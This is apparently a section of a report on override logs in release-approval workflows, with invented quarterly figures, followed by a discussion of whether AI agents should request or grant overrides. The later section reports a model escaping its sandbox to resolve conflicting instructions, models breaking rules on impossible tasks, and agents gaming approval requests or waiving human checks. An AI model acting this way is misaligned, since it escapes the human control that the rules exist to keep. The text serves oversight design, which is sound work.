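### Reading the override log

An override log is useful only if someone can reconstruct why each override happened. Each entry should include the overridden rule, the reason, the rules and authorization lists in force at the time, who had done which steps, and who was available. Barrett and colleagues attach a ticket or case number to log entries so that a program can check them. For instance, if a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the program can confirm that the case belongs to that customer.

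With these records, a program can sort overrides by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first "no":

1. Did the workflow have a valid assignment before anyone started? If not, it was unsatisfiable.
2. Was there still a valid assignment, given who had done the earlier steps? If not, the workflow was stuck.
3. Was there still one that used only available participants? If not, the cause was absence.

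If every answer is yes, the task could have finished within the rules. Someone should then find out whether the wait was too long, the rule seemed pointless, or the override was misused.

The following numbers are invented and cover a 13-week quarter in which the organisation had no forward-looking monitor. Routine releases skipped the security review. Sensitive releases followed the first six rules for eight weeks and all seven for the remaining five.

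| Type of release | Completed | Unsatisfiable | Stuck | Absence | Could have finished | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 420 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2.9% |
| Sensitive, six rules | 80 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| Sensitive, seven rules | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 520 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 9.2% |

The organisation should act on the 20 overrides under seven rules without waiting for a threshold. Even one override shows that every similar release will need another, so the program should extract the conflict set and send it to the owners of the five rules in it. The 12 stuck releases all began with a request from h1, and fixing them requires a monitor that looks ahead, not a change to the rules. Fixing these two problems could have prevented 32 of the 48 overrides.

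A threshold is more useful for absences, since no team can prevent all of them. The threshold should depend on how much protection the overrides remove. Suppose an approval rule stops 90% of harmful changes, and people override it for 2% of releases. If those releases contain 2% of the harmful changes, the rule still stops about 88%. If they contain 30%, it stops only 63%. Emergency releases may well be riskier than average because people prepare them in a hurry, so even a low override rate can matter.

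Suppose the organisation decides to redesign its approval arrangements if absences cause overrides in more than 2% of releases. Routine releases are just below this limit, at 8 in 420 (1.9%), while sensitive releases under six rules are above it, at 4 in 80 (5%). With so few cases, the higher rate for sensitive releases could be due to chance. Even if the true rate were 2%, four or more overrides would occur in 80 releases about 8% of the time. The organisation could reasonably collect another month of data before hiring an approver, but it should name a deputy straight away because that takes little effort.

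A low rate can also mean that people have stopped recording their workarounds. In the invented quarter, the organisation completed 10 sensitive and 30 routine releases a week under six rules, and 4 sensitive and 36 routine under seven. The weekly total stayed at 40, so staff probably relabelled sensitive changes as routine to avoid a rule they could not meet. Over five weeks, about 30 releases would have skipped their security review without appearing in the override log, which contains only 20 overrides for that period's sensitive releases.

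The organisation can find unrecorded breaches by running every completed release through the checker and looking for invalid assignments that have no override. This won't detect mislabelled changes or shared passwords, so someone should also inspect a sample of routine releases. Managers should not set staff a target for reducing overrides, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop recording them.

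### Whether agents should request or grant overrides

An agent is often the first to encounter a conflict, which is a good reason to let it request an override. In *ImpossibleBench*, two OpenAI models broke the rules much less often when they could hand an impossible task to a human. Without a clear way to report a conflict, an agent may resolve it alone. OpenAI describes a model that received conflicting instructions about where to post its results and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to follow one of them.

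The argument against allowing requests is that they use up human attention and may be misleading. Users already approve almost all of Claude Code's permission prompts. An agent under an attacker's control could write a persuasive justification, or send requests until someone approves one. It could also learn from detailed refusals how to get round the policy. Barrett and colleagues recognise this last risk with human users, and suggest attaching a token to a refusal. The user passes the token to the policy team, which can use it to diagnose the refusal.

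The same method would suit agents. The agent would submit the token, and the human would see the checker's account of the conflict instead of relying on the agent's. Reid and colleagues note that approval checkpoints can sit in an agent's harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. If the harness also handles override requests, it can combine duplicates and keep the action blocked until a human decides. With these limits, letting agents make requests seems better than leaving them to choose between staying silent and finding a workaround.

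Letting agents grant overrides is harder to justify, although there are arguments for it. An agent is available at any hour and may judge some dangers better than a tired person. In Anthropic's study, a classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. Requiring human approval for every exception may slow decisions without improving them.

But many of these rules exist to require a human or an independent check, and an agent that can waive such a rule effectively has the authority the rule was meant to withhold. The first six release rules require two humans to take part. If b1 could waive human approval, one would be enough, and an attacker who took over b1 could bypass the second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar weakness when everyone who approves an action uses the same kind of workstation, because an attacker who can compromise one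 workstation can probably compromise several. For some very risky operations, they require confirmation from a separate, more secure phone. Several agents running on one model share this kind of weakness, so having a second agent confirm the override may add little protection.

Agents can still apply exceptions that humans have defined in advance, such as passing approval to a named deputy when h1 is absent. The rules can also let agents stop work, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release. A human should approve any other override. Some urgent tasks will then wait overnight, and an organisation that cannot accept the delay should pay for someone to be on call.
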